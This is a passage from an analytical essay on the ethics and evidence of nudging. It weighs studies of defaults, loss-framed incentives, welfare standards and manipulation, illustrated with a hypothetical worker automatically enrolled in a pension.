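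Maier and colleagues conclude that no evidence remains that nudges are effective, but this doesn't show that no nudge works, because they also found that effects differed a lot between studies. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, had a corrected average effect of 0.12 or 0.23, and they call the evidence on these undecided. Some nudges can have very large effects even when the average is near zero. Automatic enrolment, for example, more than doubled pension participation at the company that Madrian and Shea studied.

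In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided the publication problem by collecting every trial, published or not, from two of the largest American "nudge units", which test nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges.

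According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, how susceptible people are to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. If this is right, nudges rarely lead people to choices they don't want, which should reassure paternalists. But nudges would also do little for people who don't yet want to exercise or quit smoking.

### Putting money at risk

Loss framing seems to have a stronger effect when money is involved. In *Framing Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity Among Overweight and Obese Adults*, Patel and colleagues (2016) gave 281 employees a goal of 7,000 steps a day for 13 weeks. One group earned $1.40 for each day they reached the goal. Another started each month with $42 and lost $1.40 for each day they missed it. A third entered a daily lottery worth about the same on average, and a control group got only feedback on their steps.

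The control group reached the goal on 30 per cent of days, the gain group on 35, the lottery group on 36 and the loss group on 45. Only the loss group clearly did better than the control group. The evidence that loss framing beat gain framing is weaker, because the researchers compared each scheme with the control group, and the margins of error for the loss and gain groups overlap. The loss group walked 861 more steps a day than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Once the payments stopped, none of the incentive groups walked more than the control group.

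Halpern, French and colleagues (2015) put some smokers' own money at risk in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*. The 2,538 participants were smokers who worked for CVS Caremark, an American pharmacy company, or had a relative or friend who did. Some could earn about $800 by quitting. Others first had to deposit $150, which they got back with about $650 more if they quit and lost if they didn't. A comparison group got only the usual information and free help with quitting.

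In the simplest version of both schemes, a smoker who quits ends up $800 better off than one who fails. With the deposit, the smoker gains $650 by quitting or loses $150 by failing. If losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, that difference feels like 650 + 2.25 × 150 = $987.50. But loss aversion also discourages people from signing up. A smoker with a one-in-four chance of quitting would gain $50 on average from the deposit scheme, since 0.25 × 650 − 0.75 × 150 = 50. Weighting the possible loss by 2.25 reduces this to about −$91, so the smoker would decline.

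Of the smokers offered a deposit scheme, 13.7 per cent accepted, compared with 90.0 per cent of those offered rewards. Including people who declined, 15.7 per cent of the reward group stayed off cigarettes for six months, compared with 10.2 per cent of the deposit group and 6.0 per cent of those given the usual help.

Among people who accepted the scheme they were offered, 52.3 per cent quit with deposits and 17.1 per cent with rewards. This comparison overstates the advantage of deposits, because smokers willing to stake $150 on quitting are probably more likely to quit anyway. Halpern and colleagues estimated that among the 13.7 per cent of people who would accept either scheme, the quit rate would be 13.2 percentage points higher with deposits than with rewards, with a plausible range of 3.1 to 22.8. That estimate assumes that people who would accept a deposit had about nine times the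 odds of quitting of those who would accept only a reward. If they had 23 times the odds, the top of the plausible range, the advantage shrinks to 6.4 points and could be zero.

The effects of both schemes faded. By twelve months, about half of those who had quit could no longer prove with a test that they were off cigarettes, and only the rewards still did better than the usual help. In The Pharmaceutical Journal, Sunstein calls deposits the better way to help people quit, but thinks rewards are "much better bets" unless someone finds a way to get smokers to enrol in deposit schemes. Smokers who pay a deposit have at least agreed in advance to risk their money, whereas people who are sent a frightening letter haven't agreed to receive it.

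### What loss framing costs people

Loss framing makes failure unpleasant, and many people fail. In the trial by Patel and colleagues, the loss group missed the goal on 55 per cent of days. Over a 30-day month, that is 16.5 deductions, or $23.10 out of the original $42. If a loss feels 2.25 times as strong as a gain, the deductions feel like $52, which leaves the average member of that group about $10 below zero. The average member of the gain group earned $14.70 and lost nothing. By this estimate, the loss group had a worse month, even though they walked more and kept more money ($18.90 on average).

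The calculation assumes that losses hurt as much as their weight in decisions implies. But researchers estimate λ from people's choices, and people may overestimate how bad a loss will feel. If so, the walkers suffer less than the calculation suggests, but they walk because they misjudge their own feelings.

The threat of a loss can also tempt people to cheat. *The Negative Consequences of Loss Framed Performance Incentives* finds that paying workers a bonus in advance and threatening to take it back can backfire by encouraging them to game the target. Similarly, someone can avoid losing $1.40 by shaking a step counter instead of going for a walk. Cheating was harder in the smoking trial by Halpern and colleagues, who tested saliva for traces of nicotine.

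Calorie labels on menus can make people feel bad, even though they exploit no bias and only state a fact. Linda Thunström (2019), in *Welfare effects of nudges*, found that the labels impose an "emotional tax" on people with little self-control over what they eat. These people are also among those the labels should help most, so counting only the calories they avoid would overstate how much better off they are.

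The same goes for fear and shame. A smoker who quits after seeing the advertisement showing a missing jaw may well be glad it was frightening. Another may be just as frightened, try to quit, fail, and feel ashamed. A trial that counts only how many people quit doesn't measure the second smoker's distress.

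## By what standard is a person better off?

A person can save more or walk more and still be worse off overall, so the paternalistic exception needs a broader test of benefit than measures like these.

Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) takes three premises behind this practice from the economist Douglas Bernheim: people are the best judges of their own well-being, their judgments rest on coherent and stable preferences, and they choose according to those preferences. On this view, if Ruth stays in her pension scheme, she prefers to be in it. But if her employer had left it to her to sign up, she would have stayed out, and we would conclude by the same reasoning that she prefers to be out. So her staying doesn't show that the default helped her.

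### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein say a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) explains in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'* that the aim is welfare, and that people's own judgments are a good though imperfect test of it. The test is often easy to apply. He imagines Luke, who has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medicine, and Edna, a professor who thinks joining her university's pension is a terrific idea but has not got round to it. Text messages from a doctor help Luke, and automatic enrolment helps Edna. Both wanted the result beforehand and are glad of it afterwards.

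Ruth is a harder case than Edna, because the phrase leaves open whether her judgment at thirty or at sixty-seven counts. The older Ruth knows more, including what retirement costs. But her view is lopsided, since her younger self has already gone without the money and she only has to enjoy the pension. People might be glad of almost any sacrifice their younger selves made for them.

A nudge can also produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. Sunstein describes Mary, whom a default puts into a cheap "Bronze" health plan with limited cover. She likes it and has no interest in switching. If the default were instead an expensive "Gold" plan with fuller cover, she would like that too. By the standard of her later approval, each default is right. Sunstein concedes that this standard doesn't settle which plan is better and that someone has to look into Mary's welfare directly. He thinks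 it still narrows the options, because it rules out any plan that she would come to dislike. He admits that this may not be entirely comforting, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother.

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that later approval is stable enough even for this. Another of Sunstein's characters, Thomas, agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. He would have refused if the doctor had stressed what he could lose by having it. Sunstein assumes that Thomas will be content either way. Sugden (2017), in a reply also called *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, asks what happens if Thomas reads a medical website with the opposite emphasis shortly before surgery. He may wish he had refused. Thomas's opinion about what makes him better off depends on the framing, so the doctor can't use it to decide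 which framing to give him.

People can also judge from ignorance. Ruth at thirty might change her mind if she learned that leaving means giving up her employer's contributions. It seems fairer to ask what she would think if she knew this than to hold her to a mistake. Sunstein raises the possibility of asking what people would think with all the relevant information and no bias. But each correction makes the judgment less Ruth's own and more a prediction by whoever makes the correction.

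A person's preferences can conflict at a single moment, as when a smoker lights a cigarette while wishing to quit. Thaler and Sunstein picture such a person as a planner with long-term aims and a doer who gives in to temptation, and they side with the planner. Sugden accepts this where people admit they have a problem, but doubts that many do. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70 per cent said yes. Sugden replies that the question covered every area of life and any issue, however small. The question also began by mentioning that many people believe they have such an issue, which is a nudge towards answering yes.

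He would rather count people who restrict themselves, such as online gamblers who lock their own accounts for a while. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or one for every 900 users. That is not a tiny number over a year, and a gambler with very little self-control may never lock an account. Neither figure shows how many people want help with saving.

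### Setting suspect choices aside

Behavioural welfare economics is the attempt to measure people's well-being from their choices while allowing for their biases. A well-known experiment with coffee mugs shows the difficulty. Students who had just received a mug typically wanted at least $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups were choosing between leaving with a mug and leaving with cash. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) observe in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the gap looks irrational, but that doesn't settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

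Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule for such cases, which Infante and colleagues set out. It separates the things a person chooses between from the "ancillary conditions", such as the default or the display, which may affect the choice but which the policymaker treats as irrelevant to welfare. The rule then works in three steps:

1. If the person prefers A to B under all conditions, A is better for them.
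2. If the preference changes with the conditions, there is no ranking.
3. The policymaker discards choices made under conditions that impaired the person's attention, use of information or ability to act on a decision, and tries again with the rest.

Ruth stays in the scheme if she is enrolled by default and stays out if she is not, so at first the rule ranks neither option above the other. But suppose she often leaves letters from the scheme unopened, and gives her full attention to a form that makes her tick yes or no. The policymaker then discards the choices she made by default and keeps the one on the form. If she ticked no, the rule implies that she is better off outside the scheme and that enrolling her by default would make her worse off.

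The rule is less useful with the mugs. Sellers and choosers both paid attention and knew what they were being offered, so there is no obvious reason to discard either valuation.

It can also be unclear what counts as an impairment. In another study that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later, and were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. A policymaker could discard those choices on the ground that hunger distorts judgment. But a worker who will eat the snack late in the afternoon may have a better idea of what he will want then if he is hungry when he chooses. Someone has to decide which choice to trust, and can't do so by looking only at the choices.

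Defaults raise the same question about inertia. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) calculates the best default contribution rate under several explanations of why workers stick with the default, including the cost of opting out, procrastination, inattention, and a tendency to treat the default as an anchor. According to *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020), the best rate was much the same under each explanation, and it was the rate that the fewest workers would leave. If so, an employer could choose a good default without knowing why people keep it.

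Goldin and Reck reach a less convenient result when the employer can also get workers to choose for themselves. In their model, a worker acts as if leaving the default had a cost, γ (gamma), and leaves only if the best alternative is worth more than the default by at least that much. But the actual cost of the effort may be only a share of γ, called π (pi), which is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the best contribution rate is worth $300 more to a worker than the default, but the worker acts as if switching would cost $2,000, and so keeps the default. If all of that cost is real (π = 1), staying is sensible, because switching would leave the worker $1,700 worse off. If only 5% of it is real (π = 0.05), switching would cost $100, and staying leaves the worker $200 worse off. The worker makes the same choice in both cases, so we can estimate the cost workers act on (γ) from data on their choices,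 but not the share of it that is real (π).

If the cost is mostly real, the employer should set a default that few people will want to leave, and making everyone choose would be the worst policy. If the cost is mostly a mistake, the employer should make everyone choose, either by having no default or by setting one so unattractive that people leave it. At the firm that Goldin and Reck studied, the dividing line was a real cost of 8 per cent of γ, or about $160 for the median employee. Half an hour with Ruth's form probably costs her less than that, but a weekend comparing pension funds might cost more. The best policy also changes if people choose badly. If they tend to save too little, the case for a high default is stronger.

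### The error-free person inside

All these methods assume that a person has a true preference which bias hides. Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call trying to work out what people would have chosen under those conditions "preference purification". They object that it treats a human being as an "inner rational agent" trapped in a psychological shell. In their view, it uses psychology to explain the shell's errors but assumes that the agent's rationality needs no explanation.

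They test the idea on Joe, who chooses whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria display. Joe's double, SuperReasoner, has the same tastes and feelings but also perfect information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle whether health or enjoyment matters more. If they don't, he may as well follow his inclination and take whatever is at the front, as Joe does. His choice would then depend on the display even though he had made no mistake in reasoning, so removing Joe's errors would not have uncovered a hidden preference between fruit and cake.

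One could reply that the inner agent is the slow, reflective part of the mind, which some psychologists call System 2, and the shell is the fast, automatic part. Infante and colleagues answer that the reflective part evolved later and seems mainly to support the automatic part. There is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of consistent preferences by itself.

Reflection can make a person's preferences consistent, but it may do so by creating a new preference. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred a sure $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. His own theory of rational choice forbids this combination. If each gamble is treated as a lottery with 100 tickets, 89 of the tickets in each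 pair pay the same whichever gamble he picks. The other 11 offer either a certain $500,000 or ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million, so he should choose the safer option in both pairs or in neither. Savage decided that he preferred the certain $500,000 on those 11 tickets, reversed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

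The objection is weaker where there is an independent measure of success. Infante and colleagues accept that a household that pays more than it needs to for identical electricity has probably made a mistake. Edna's case is not much harder, because she already says she wants to join. Ruth's choice between money at thirty and money at sixty-seven is more like the choice between cake and fruit, although her employer's contributions are a strong reason to stay.

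*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck 2023) defends purification, arguing that it doesn't need an inner agent if rationality is structural, meaning that it concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together and not how the person reasons. This answers the complaint about psychology, but Savage could have made his attitudes fit together in two ways, so a demand for coherence may still leave a policymaker with more than one "true" preference to choose from. Infante and colleagues would let a doctor reconcile an unconscious patient's inconsistent earlier answers to choose a treatment, as long as nobody claims that the patient held the reconciled preferences all along.

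### What an outsider can know

Even if Ruth has a true preference, somebody must find out what it is. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman have argued that paternalists face a knowledge problem. To correct a bias, a policymaker has to know what people would want without it, how strong the bias is, how far people already compensate for it, and how all of this varies from person to person. Ruth may know she is bad at saving and have a standing order that moves money into savings on payday. An employer who doesn't know about the standing order will correct a problem she has already dealt with.

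The argument has a long history. John Stuart Mill thought that society interferes on the basis of general presumptions, which may be wrong or, even if right, misapplied to individuals. Friedrich Hayek based his case for liberty largely on outsiders' ignorance of what individuals know. Sunstein grants that choosers usually know more about their own lives than officials do. But he replies that to choose well, people must predict how they will feel, and knowing how they feel now may not be enough. An outsider with technical expertise can sometimes predict better. A pension adviser who has talked to hundreds of retired people probably knows better than Ruth what it is like to live on a small pension, though not how badly she needs the money this month.

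Sunstein therefore proposes a working presumption that outsiders should treat people as the best judges of their own well-being, to the extent that those people are adequately informed and sufficiently free of biases. Policymakers can apply it by finding out what people choose when they are well informed, when they have to choose actively, when they are free of present bias and unrealistic optimism, and when they consider every aspect of the decision. Ruth's employer could ask one group of new staff to tick yes or no and see how many join. If 90 per cent did, the default would match what most people want, but Ruth could still be among the 10 per cent who don't want to join.

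He adds that most nudges correct people's choice of means and leave their ends alone, as a satellite navigation device picks a route to the driver's destination. Bernheim draws a similar distinction with Norma, who wants an apple and picks the wrong box. An outsider can correct her about the box without telling her which fruit to like. As Sunstein recognizes, however, the distinction depends on how the end is described. Norma may want the apple as a good snack, and the snack as part of a good day. If the end is simply a good life, nearly every choice is a means that an outsider may correct. If Ruth's end is a comfortable old age, leaving the scheme is a poor means to it, but her end could equally be an enjoyable decade in her thirties.

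Sunstein would also let outsiders override the presumption when people's choices lead to a life that is bad on any reasonable view, though he thinks many kinds of life are good and urges caution. This limit may be sensible, but where it applies, the person's own judgment is no longer the standard.

### Forty workers

A policy can make people better off overall while making some of them worse off. Suppose a default gets 40 more workers to save. Of these, 28 gain $500 each, or $14,000 in total. The other 12 have card debt they could have paid off with their contributions, and they lose $800 each, or $9,600 in total. The net gain is $4,400. If 25 workers gained and 15 lost, there would still be a net gain of $500, but with 24 and 16 there would be a net loss of $800.

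These sums give a dollar the same weight for everyone. If a dollar matters one and a half times as much to workers in debt, the losses count as $14,400 and the total is already negative.

A positive total may not justify the default to the 12. None of them benefits from the $4,400, so the paternalistic exception, read literally, covers only the other 28.

The employer could say that it didn't know who would lose. A worker picked at random from the 40 has a 70 per cent chance of gaining $500 and a 30 per cent chance of losing $800, an average gain of $110, and many people would take that bet. But the 12 who would lose know they have card debt, so they would have good reason to turn it down.

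The employer could also point out that anyone may leave the scheme. Sunstein argues in his 2026 paper that nudges often have significant advantages over mandates when people differ. That is a good reason to prefer a default to compulsion, since some debtors will opt out. But the option to leave does little to help the 12, who stay because of the same inertia the employer relied on.

The employer's stronger argument is that inertia would cost the 28 $500 each if workers had to sign up for themselves, so protecting the 12 would be at their expense. Some people will think it worse to cause a loss than to let someone miss a gain, but the employer has to set up the scheme one way or another. Its argument is weaker if it had a better option than either default, such as making everyone choose, or adding a line to the enrolment letter advising people with card debt to consider opting out. If that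 line got 6 of the 12 to leave, the net gain would rise to $9,200.

### When a nudge moves the wrong people

A nudge can reduce people's average error and still leave them worse off as a group. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a hypothetical market for sugary drinks that has two kinds of customer. "Inattentives" ignore their health and drink too much, while "health nuts" drink the right amount. When a warning label is added, the inattentives ignore it, but it scares the health nuts into giving up drinks they would have been right to enjoy. Average consumption falls as intended, even though the inattentives choose no better than before and the health nuts choose worse.

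A numerical example shows why the average is misleading. In a simple version of the model, with no taxes and no harm to other people, the welfare loss is proportional to the average of the squared errors. Errors are squared because a bigger error leads to more mistaken purchases and increases the loss from the worst of them. Suppose the two groups are the same size, inattentives overvalue a drink by $2, and health nuts value it correctly.

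| | Inattentives' error | Health nuts' error | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | $2 | $0 | $1 | 2 |
| Label lowers health nuts' valuation by $1 | $2 | −$1 | $0.50 | 2.5 |
| Label lowers inattentives' valuation by $1 | $1 | $0 | $0.50 | 0.5 |

Both labels halve the average error. One of them raises the welfare loss by a quarter, and the other cuts it by three-quarters.

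Allcott and colleagues looked for this effect in two online experiments. In one, 1,267 people made hypothetical choices between leasing a car that does 23 miles per gallon and one that does 30. The researchers measured bias by comparing each person's choices with those implied by their own answers about mileage and petrol prices. In the other, 2,619 people chose between sugary and sugar-free drinks, and about a fifth of them received the drinks they had picked. For this experiment, the researchers had to estimate bias from a nutrition quiz and a question about self-control, which required stronger assumptions.

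On average the labels worked as intended, reducing what people would pay for the less fuel-efficient car by $59 a year and for a 12-pack of sugary drinks by 43 cents. But the effects varied widely between people, and the labels did not reliably influence the people who needed them. The effect of the fuel labels had no clear relation to bias, and the drink labels had smaller effects on people with more bias. Among people who said they "definitely" drank more sugary drinks than they should, graphic health warnings had only about a third of the effect they had on everyone else.

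Allcott and colleagues then estimated the overall effect on welfare, including harm to others such as climate damage. If the fuel labels had moved everyone by the same amount, the gain would have been $4.36 per car per year. The uneven effects took away $4.43, leaving a loss of 7 cents. The drink labels produced a small gain. If the government already set the best possible tax on the less desirable product, both kinds of label would do harm, because the tax would already correct the average error and the labels would only add to the differences between people. Allcott and colleagues don't expect their exact figures to hold outside these experiments, but they suspect that uneven effects matter in many other settings.

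A pension default has most effect on people who pay no attention, which is an advantage over a label, since a label works only if people notice it. If inattentive people are also the ones who save too little, the default reaches the right group, along with some inattentive workers who have card debt.

In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler (2019) studied reports that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. They found that the reports raised welfare, but that the usual evaluations might overstate the gains by $620 million because they leave out the costs to recipients. They estimated that using an algorithm to choose which households got the reports would double the gains.

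## How do libertarian paternalists justify steering people through their biases?

The benefits of steering people are hard to measure and rarely reach everyone, so libertarian paternalists also argue that some default has to exist anyway, that people remain free to opt out, and that setting a default is not manipulation. If these arguments work, they help defend Ruth's employer even if nobody can show that Ruth benefited.

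### Some default has to exist

Ruth's employer has to start its staff either inside the scheme or outside it, and inertia will keep many of them there. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, calls it pointless to object to choice architecture as such, because nobody can avoid it, and even the weather nudges people. On this argument, enrolling Ruth adds no new influence and only puts her inertia to better use.

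This is a good reply to an employer who makes staff sign up for themselves and claims to be leaving them alone. But an employer can also make everyone choose. Carroll, Choi and colleagues, in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), studied a large American financial company that had done this unintentionally. Until November 1997, new staff had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k). The form came in a packet with others that the law required, and the personnel department reminded people who forgot to return it. Only about 5 per cent failed to do so. The company then switched to enrolment by telephone, purely for convenience, and people who did nothing stayed out of the plan.

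Three months after starting work, 69 per cent of those hired under the old system, which had a deadline, had joined the pension, compared with 41 per cent of those hired under the new one. The later group took thirty months to reach 69 per cent. The contribution rates that the earlier hires chose at once were similar on average to those that the later hires reached after thirty months, so the deadline doesn't seem to have made people careless.

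An active choice blocks inertia, just as a cooling-off period blocks rashness. It also gives someone like Ruth an easy chance to say no. If 69 per cent of new hires joined and about 5 per cent never returned the form, roughly a quarter must have declined, even though the company added at least 50 cents to each dollar saved, up to 5 per cent of pay. Automatic enrolment would probably have kept some of them in the plan.

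An employer that can get 95 per cent of staff to answer a question doesn't have to use their inertia. A defender can point out that this company still had a default, since it left out anyone who didn't return the form, but few people ended up with that default.

The better reply is that making people choose burdens them. The form takes time, may arrive in a bad week, and may include questions they don't understand. Carroll and colleagues find in their model that active choice is best when people tend to procrastinate and need very different saving rates. They favour a default when workers know less than the employer about what suits them, and would probably use one for the choice of funds. Sunstein adds that some people would rather not choose, and that respecting this preference isn't paternalistic. An employer could respect it by adding a third box to the form, "do whatever you recommend",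 though Ruth wouldn't tick it.

An effect the employer can't avoid also differs from one it is aiming at. Suppose all the staff stopped procrastinating overnight. An employer who had never thought about its opt-in rule could carry on as before. But if an employer had enrolled everyone to raise saving, its plan would partly fail when Ruth opted out, because it was relying on her inertia. Sunstein's comparison with the weather ignores this difference. Yet Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counts only deliberate influence as manipulation, so by his own account a snowstorm can't manipulate anyone.

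A defender may answer that an employer who has read the research and still makes people sign up knows that inertia will keep some of them out. That seems right, so both employers have to answer for their defaults, but they may still be doing different things.

The argument covers only what a designer can't leave out, such as a default or the order of a list. A health department doesn't have to send a frightening letter. Sunstein accepts that some nudges are optional, and he defends those on the grounds that they benefit people.

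### Free to leave

Critics say that nudging threatens people's agency. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2015) replies that people keep all of their agency because nudges leave them free to choose. Ruth, for example, can fill in the form whenever she likes.

Rebonato (2014), in *A Critical Assessment of Libertarian Paternalism*, distinguishes an effective ability to reverse a nudge from a nominal one. The more attached people are to the status quo, the less effective their nominal ability to reverse it becomes. Libertarian paternalists therefore can't easily claim that inertia is strong enough to keep many people saving but too weak to keep anyone saving against their wishes.

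Defenders answer that people do reject defaults they dislike. Sunstein cites a study of thermostats in the offices of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The pension evidence also supports this, since three-quarters of the workers whose employer set a 12 per cent default had left it within a year. But a quarter had not, and Carroll and colleagues write that "even bad defaults are sticky". They cite research in which many employees stayed out of a pension although joining would have been close to free money.

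Neither set of examples shows how many people are stuck. Suppose an employer enrols a hundred workers. Fifteen opt out, sixty would have joined anyway, and the other twenty-five are in the scheme only because of the default. The right to leave helped the fifteen. The sixty didn't need it, and nor did those of the twenty-five who, like Edna, wanted a pension but hadn't got round to joining. Rebonato's objection applies to the rest of the twenty-five, who want to leave but don't. There could be two of them or twenty, and we can't tell from the number who opted out.

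The people who stay against their wishes tend to be those with little to lose, because a worker who needs the money for rent will probably find the form. But as the earlier arithmetic of delay showed, people put up with modest losses for a long time. The freedom to leave therefore protects them better against a sudden disaster than against a small, steady loss.

How well the freedom to leave works depends partly on the employer and the scheme. A shorter form, or a reminder just before the refund period ends, might help many people like Ruth leave without disturbing those who are content. An employer that believes nearly all its staff are glad to be enrolled has little reason to fear such changes, while one that resists them because too many people would leave is relying on members who don't want to be enrolled.

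### Does a default manipulate people?

Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He includes "sufficiently" because the definition would otherwise cover a friend who recommends something in a cheerful voice. The qualifier also makes manipulation a matter of degree, with subliminal advertising as a clear case.

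This definition applies whether or not the person benefits. The philosopher Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as influence that makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically or likely not in their self-interest. Sunstein objects that a buyer can be manipulated into choosing a car that she then greatly enjoys. If he is right, showing that Ruth is better off doesn't prove that her employer didn't manipulate her. The employer could only argue that the benefit excuses the manipulation.

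His treatment of framing is harder to follow. He thinks it mildly manipulative for an official to warn that a habit triples the risk of death if the risk rises only from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He sees a good argument that a campaign stressing what people lose by wasting energy is not manipulative, because they can still work out the overall effects. But American banks told customers "Don't lose" their overdraft protection, an expensive service, and he says it is reasonable to call this manipulation.

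Both the campaign and the banks used loss aversion, and the banks' customers could also do the arithmetic. Sunstein points out that the banks were serving themselves, but self-interest isn't part of his definition. A more convincing difference is that "protection" was a flattering name for a costly product, which made the product harder for customers to evaluate. If that is the difference that matters, whether a loss frame is acceptable depends on whether it is honest, not on who gains from it.

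Sunstein finds defaults easy to defend when people take them as advice, because advice appeals to their judgment. He finds them less straightforward when they work through inertia. He writes that the official who sets such a default is in a sense "exploiting System 1", the automatic side of the mind, although elsewhere he resists the word "exploit". He still concludes that the official isn't manipulating anyone, as long as she hides nothing, because an opt-in rule would also stick through inertia and because people reject defaults they really dislike.

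So his answer about manipulation depends on the other two arguments, and Ruth is a difficult case for both because her employer could have asked her to tick yes or no, and she wants to leave but hasn't. Under his definition, the default itself doesn't engage her reflection at all, but the letter about it does, since it tells her that she is enrolled and how to get out. We have to judge for ourselves whether a letter that she reads, agrees with and puts in a drawer engages her "sufficiently", because the definition doesn't make that clear.

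Even if the default does manipulate Ruth, it might be justified. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein separates what manipulation is from when it is wrong. Manipulating a spouse to reduce a serious risk to her health could be right even if manipulation is presumptively wrong. In the 2015 essay, he imagines a manipulator who cares only about other people's welfare, has all the knowledge he needs and never makes a mistake. Sunstein says we should celebrate this person if welfare is all that matters.

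He doesn't think many manipulators are like this. Most have aims of their own or know too little about the person they are manipulating, and he asks why anyone who meant well wouldn't try persuasion first. There are some good reasons not to, since there may be no time, the person may be a child, or frightening pictures on cigarette packets may save lives that a plain statement of the facts would not. The first two hardly apply to a pension, which an employer has years to explain to adults. The third might apply if explaining doesn't get people to save.

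Consent is a stronger justification. Sunstein gives the example of an alcoholic who asks his wife to use any technique she can think of, including manipulation, to help him quit. The workers who signed up for Save More Tomorrow also asked for help, in their case with saving, but Ruth didn't ask for anything. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, accepts that people can object to manipulative nudges even when the motives are good, "certainly if people have not consented to them".

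Sunstein has also proposed a moral right not to be manipulated. In *Manipulation As Theft* (2022), he argues that Kantians should accept this right because manipulation insults a person's dignity, and that people who care only about welfare should accept it because manipulation replaces the choices of those who know their own lives with the choices of outsiders who don't.

A legal right is harder to write, because a general law against manipulation might be vague and forbid too much. Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, would probably start by banning the worst practices, which he compares to theft. One of his examples is automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time.

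Ruth's pension uses the same method, enrolling her automatically and taking money from her pay. The difference is in who ends up with the money. Ruth keeps hers and her employer adds to it, so nobody has stolen from her. But on Sunstein's own account, people can be manipulated without losing anything.

### Why not simply compel people?

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks libertarian paternalists don't go far enough. Her book *Against Autonomy* (2013) defends coercive paternalism, which uses mandates and bans to stop people from harming themselves. She argues that if people's errors are serious enough to justify steering them, they can also justify taking the bad option away. A smoker, for example, can ignore a warning label much more easily than a ban. On this view, it is strange to collect evidence that people choose badly and then insist on letting them choose. As Sunstein summarises her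 test, paternalism is acceptable when its benefits outweigh its costs, and may even be required.

Compulsion is also more open. Sunstein describes coercion as "usually transparent and blunt", and Rebonato, who opposes both kinds of paternalism, agrees that the coercive kind is more transparent. If the law took a pension contribution from every worker, the policy wouldn't rely on Ruth failing to return a form. She would know what was happening and whom to blame, and she could vote for a party that promised to repeal the law.

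Sunstein replies that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons, which a mandate would override. In a 2026 paper, he favours nudges when people differ, but accepts that the case for coercion gets stronger when all or most people are making a mistake. When people differ but are well informed and free of biases, he thinks it makes sense to leave them alone.

Whether a mandate beats a default therefore depends a good deal on who opts out. In the earlier example, the forty extra savers had a combined net gain of $4,400. Suppose ten of their colleagues had opted out, and a new law now forces those ten to save too. As before, each person who benefits gains $500, and each person who doesn't loses $800.

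| Of the ten who had opted out | Effect on the ten | Net result for all fifty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 had good reasons, 2 were mistaken | −$5,400 | −$1,000 |
| 2 had good reasons, 8 were mistaken | +$2,400 | +$6,800 |

In the first case, compulsion turns a useful policy into a harmful one. In the second, people were losing money because they were free to leave, and the law passes Conly's test. Sunstein allows for cases like the second. He says libertarian paternalists might support mandates where the evidence is very strong, and gives trans fats, seatbelts and retirement saving as possible examples.

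Sunstein has recently put more weight on combining nudges with stronger measures. *Nudging and Its Discontents* (Sunstein, 2026), a post from November, praises Conly's book and calls one by Rebonato the best collection of criticisms. But most of the post answers a different complaint, that nudges are trivial and distract governments from stronger measures. Sunstein replies that nobody thinks governments should only nudge, and that one can support both graphic warnings on cigarettes and stiff taxes on them. The office he ran under President Obama issued more than 2,000 regulations, and the vast majority had nothing to do with nudging.

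This is a fair answer to people who think nudges do too little, but it doesn't address the worry that some nudges work by exploiting a bias. The post distinguishes "educative" nudges, such as labels and reminders, from "architectural" ones, such as automatic enrolment, and recommends both kinds as long as they help people. It also says the worst nudges used by private companies are manipulative.

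In *Ethical Nudging*, Sunstein (2026) makes the bolder claim that ethics requires a good deal of nudging. One reason is that some nudges let people save their limited time and attention for the things they care about most. This is a strong argument for enrolling workers who find pensions boring and would be happy with any sensible scheme, but it is weaker for Ruth, who has to keep remembering a form she means to fill in.

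A mixture of compulsion and choice might suit her better. Sunstein accepts compulsory social security, and if a compulsory state pension already keeps people out of poverty in old age, they have less need for a workplace default to protect them. The employer could then ask new staff to tick yes or no, and those who ticked no would be taking a smaller risk.

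## What could be wrong with it if the person gains?

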